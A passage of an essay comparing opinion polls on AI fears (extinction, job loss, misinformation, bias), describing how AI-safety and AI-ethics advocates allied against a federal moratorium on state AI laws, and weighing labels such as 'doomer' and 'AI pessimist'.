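Many polls have only general questions about AI, so either group could claim the worried respondents as supporters. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in April and found that 41 percent were afraid of AI.

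Questions about extinction are more specific, but the answers vary greatly with the wording. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Politico poll both came after Coxon's resignation. YouGov has asked Americans about technology in general, and has also asked people in several Western countries to choose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list.

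| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, several countries | Robots or AI are among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 9–16% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Blaze, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
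| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The September warnings probably raised the last two figures, but the wording must explain part of the difference. People can be concerned about something because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could honestly tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned.

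In the YouGov poll from March, at least three in five of the Americans who feared that technology would end the human race were also concerned about its effect on misinformation. Overall, 41 percent feared extinction and 84 percent were concerned about misinformation. Even if the 16 percent who didn't report that concern all feared extinction, another 25 percent must have had both worries.

The real overlap is probably larger. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M., Clearer Thinking) reports an October 2025 study that asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 dangers. People who worried more about any one danger tended to worry more about every other, and a single underlying level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some of this may come from people who choose high numbers whatever the question. But a CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, reported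 in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways.

People can have both worries and still give one more weight. In the study by Travis M., misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three concerns, while jobs ranked fourth, bias tenth and superintelligence thirteenth. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports on a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, done for Anthropic in late 2025. Job losses were the most common fear on its list, at 64 percent, and rogue AI was the least common, at 27 percent. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so by themselves. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated present harms as more likely.

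Many people say they worry about bias in AI, the subject ethics researchers have studied most, but fewer mention it unprompted. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) found that 81 percent of 1,519 people were at least somewhat concerned about bias when asked. When 330 Americans described their fears in their own words for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), lost jobs came up 144 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times and bias 26 times.

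Jain's poll suggests that fear of extinction isn't what makes AI a political priority. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Although 27 percent thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, only about 2 percent both thought so and named AI as a top issue. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI didn't think extinction was likely, though that estimate is based on only about 180 people.

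### When grouping makes sense

These polls justify treating the two worries together in some contexts, such as estimating support for a law. A candidate who promises to regulate AI can reasonably expect votes from people worried about jobs, fraud and extinction, because many of them are the same people. Both camps distrust the same companies and want outsiders to inspect them. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

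Experts don't divide neatly into two groups either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts and the centralisation of power by 23.5 percent, the two highest shares. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Either group of critics could count both of these risks among its concerns.

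Treating the two groups as one is a mistake when somebody uses the grouping to judge whether a claim is true. Evidence about scams isn't evidence about superintelligence, even if the same voter fears both.

### Allies with different reasons

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. A short introduction mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction, and the demand itself contains no reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt explained his signature by complaining about AI that grooms children and makes money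 from advertisements.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do and leave their deeper reasons unsettled. Much of politics works this way, and nobody has to pretend to believe anything they don't. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended the approach to the two groups of AI researchers in 2021.

The alliance worked well in a fight over state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Opponents included the Future of Life Institute, 40 state attorneys general and the AI Now Institute, which mainly works on present harms. They could cooperate easily because the bill threatened the state laws each of them wanted, from laws on deepfakes to laws on catastrophes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the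 ban.

The coalition had nearly split a few days earlier. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. If the compromise had held, people who had joined to protect children or musicians might have been satisfied and left, and the others would have had to fight alone for laws on hiring software and catastrophic risk. Blackburn then decided the exemptions were too weak and withdrew her support.

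The two groups can work together to block something even if their reasons differ. Those reasons matter once opponents offer a concession, or once the allies have to write a law of their own. The Statement on Superintelligence would let the ban end if scientists found a safe way to build the technology and the public agreed. That would satisfy someone who fears extinction. Proof of safety wouldn't help a translator who fears for her job, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would replace her too, and she would have to rely on the public to refuse.

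### Other names, and a test

Several people have proposed replacements for "doomer", but each one hides something.

| Name | What it hides |
|---|---|
| AI pessimist | Whether the person expects AI to be too powerful or useless, and whether they think people can prevent the harm |
| AI safety advocate | Whether they fear extinction or ordinary accidents |
| AI prepper | That most of them want to prevent the disaster, not sit it out in a bunker |
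| AI critic | What they are criticising |
| AI risk sceptic | Which risk they doubt |
| Present-harm critic | Whether they think AI works |

Rob Bensinger's scale, with terms such as "AGI-wary" and "AGI-alarmed", is more exact about probability, but only for readers who know the range each term covers. "AI pessimist" is probably the least bad short name for someone who thinks extinction is likely, since it isn't an insult. "Worried about extinction" is only slightly longer and much clearer.

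Describing a person's position is more useful than finding the perfect name for them. It is usually enough to say what they claim has happened or will happen, how probable they think it is, and what they want done.

| Who | Claim | Probability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Superintelligence will kill everyone | Above 95% | An international ban |
| Sanders's committee staff | AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years | Not given | A robot tax, among other things |
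| Derek Mobley | Hiring software rejected him because of his age and race | A court will weigh the evidence | A lawsuit |

The table shows that one rebuttal can't answer all three. It also shows what people have left out. Sanders's staff wrote "could", which commits them to almost nothing, and the 2023 statement on extinction gave neither a probability nor a remedy. For a present harm such as Mobley's, the probability column measures the strength of the evidence, since the event has either happened or it hasn't.

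People who dismiss the warnings should pass the same test. When Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, he rejected Yudkowsky's forecast and Mobley's complaint in one sentence and gave no reason that applied to both.
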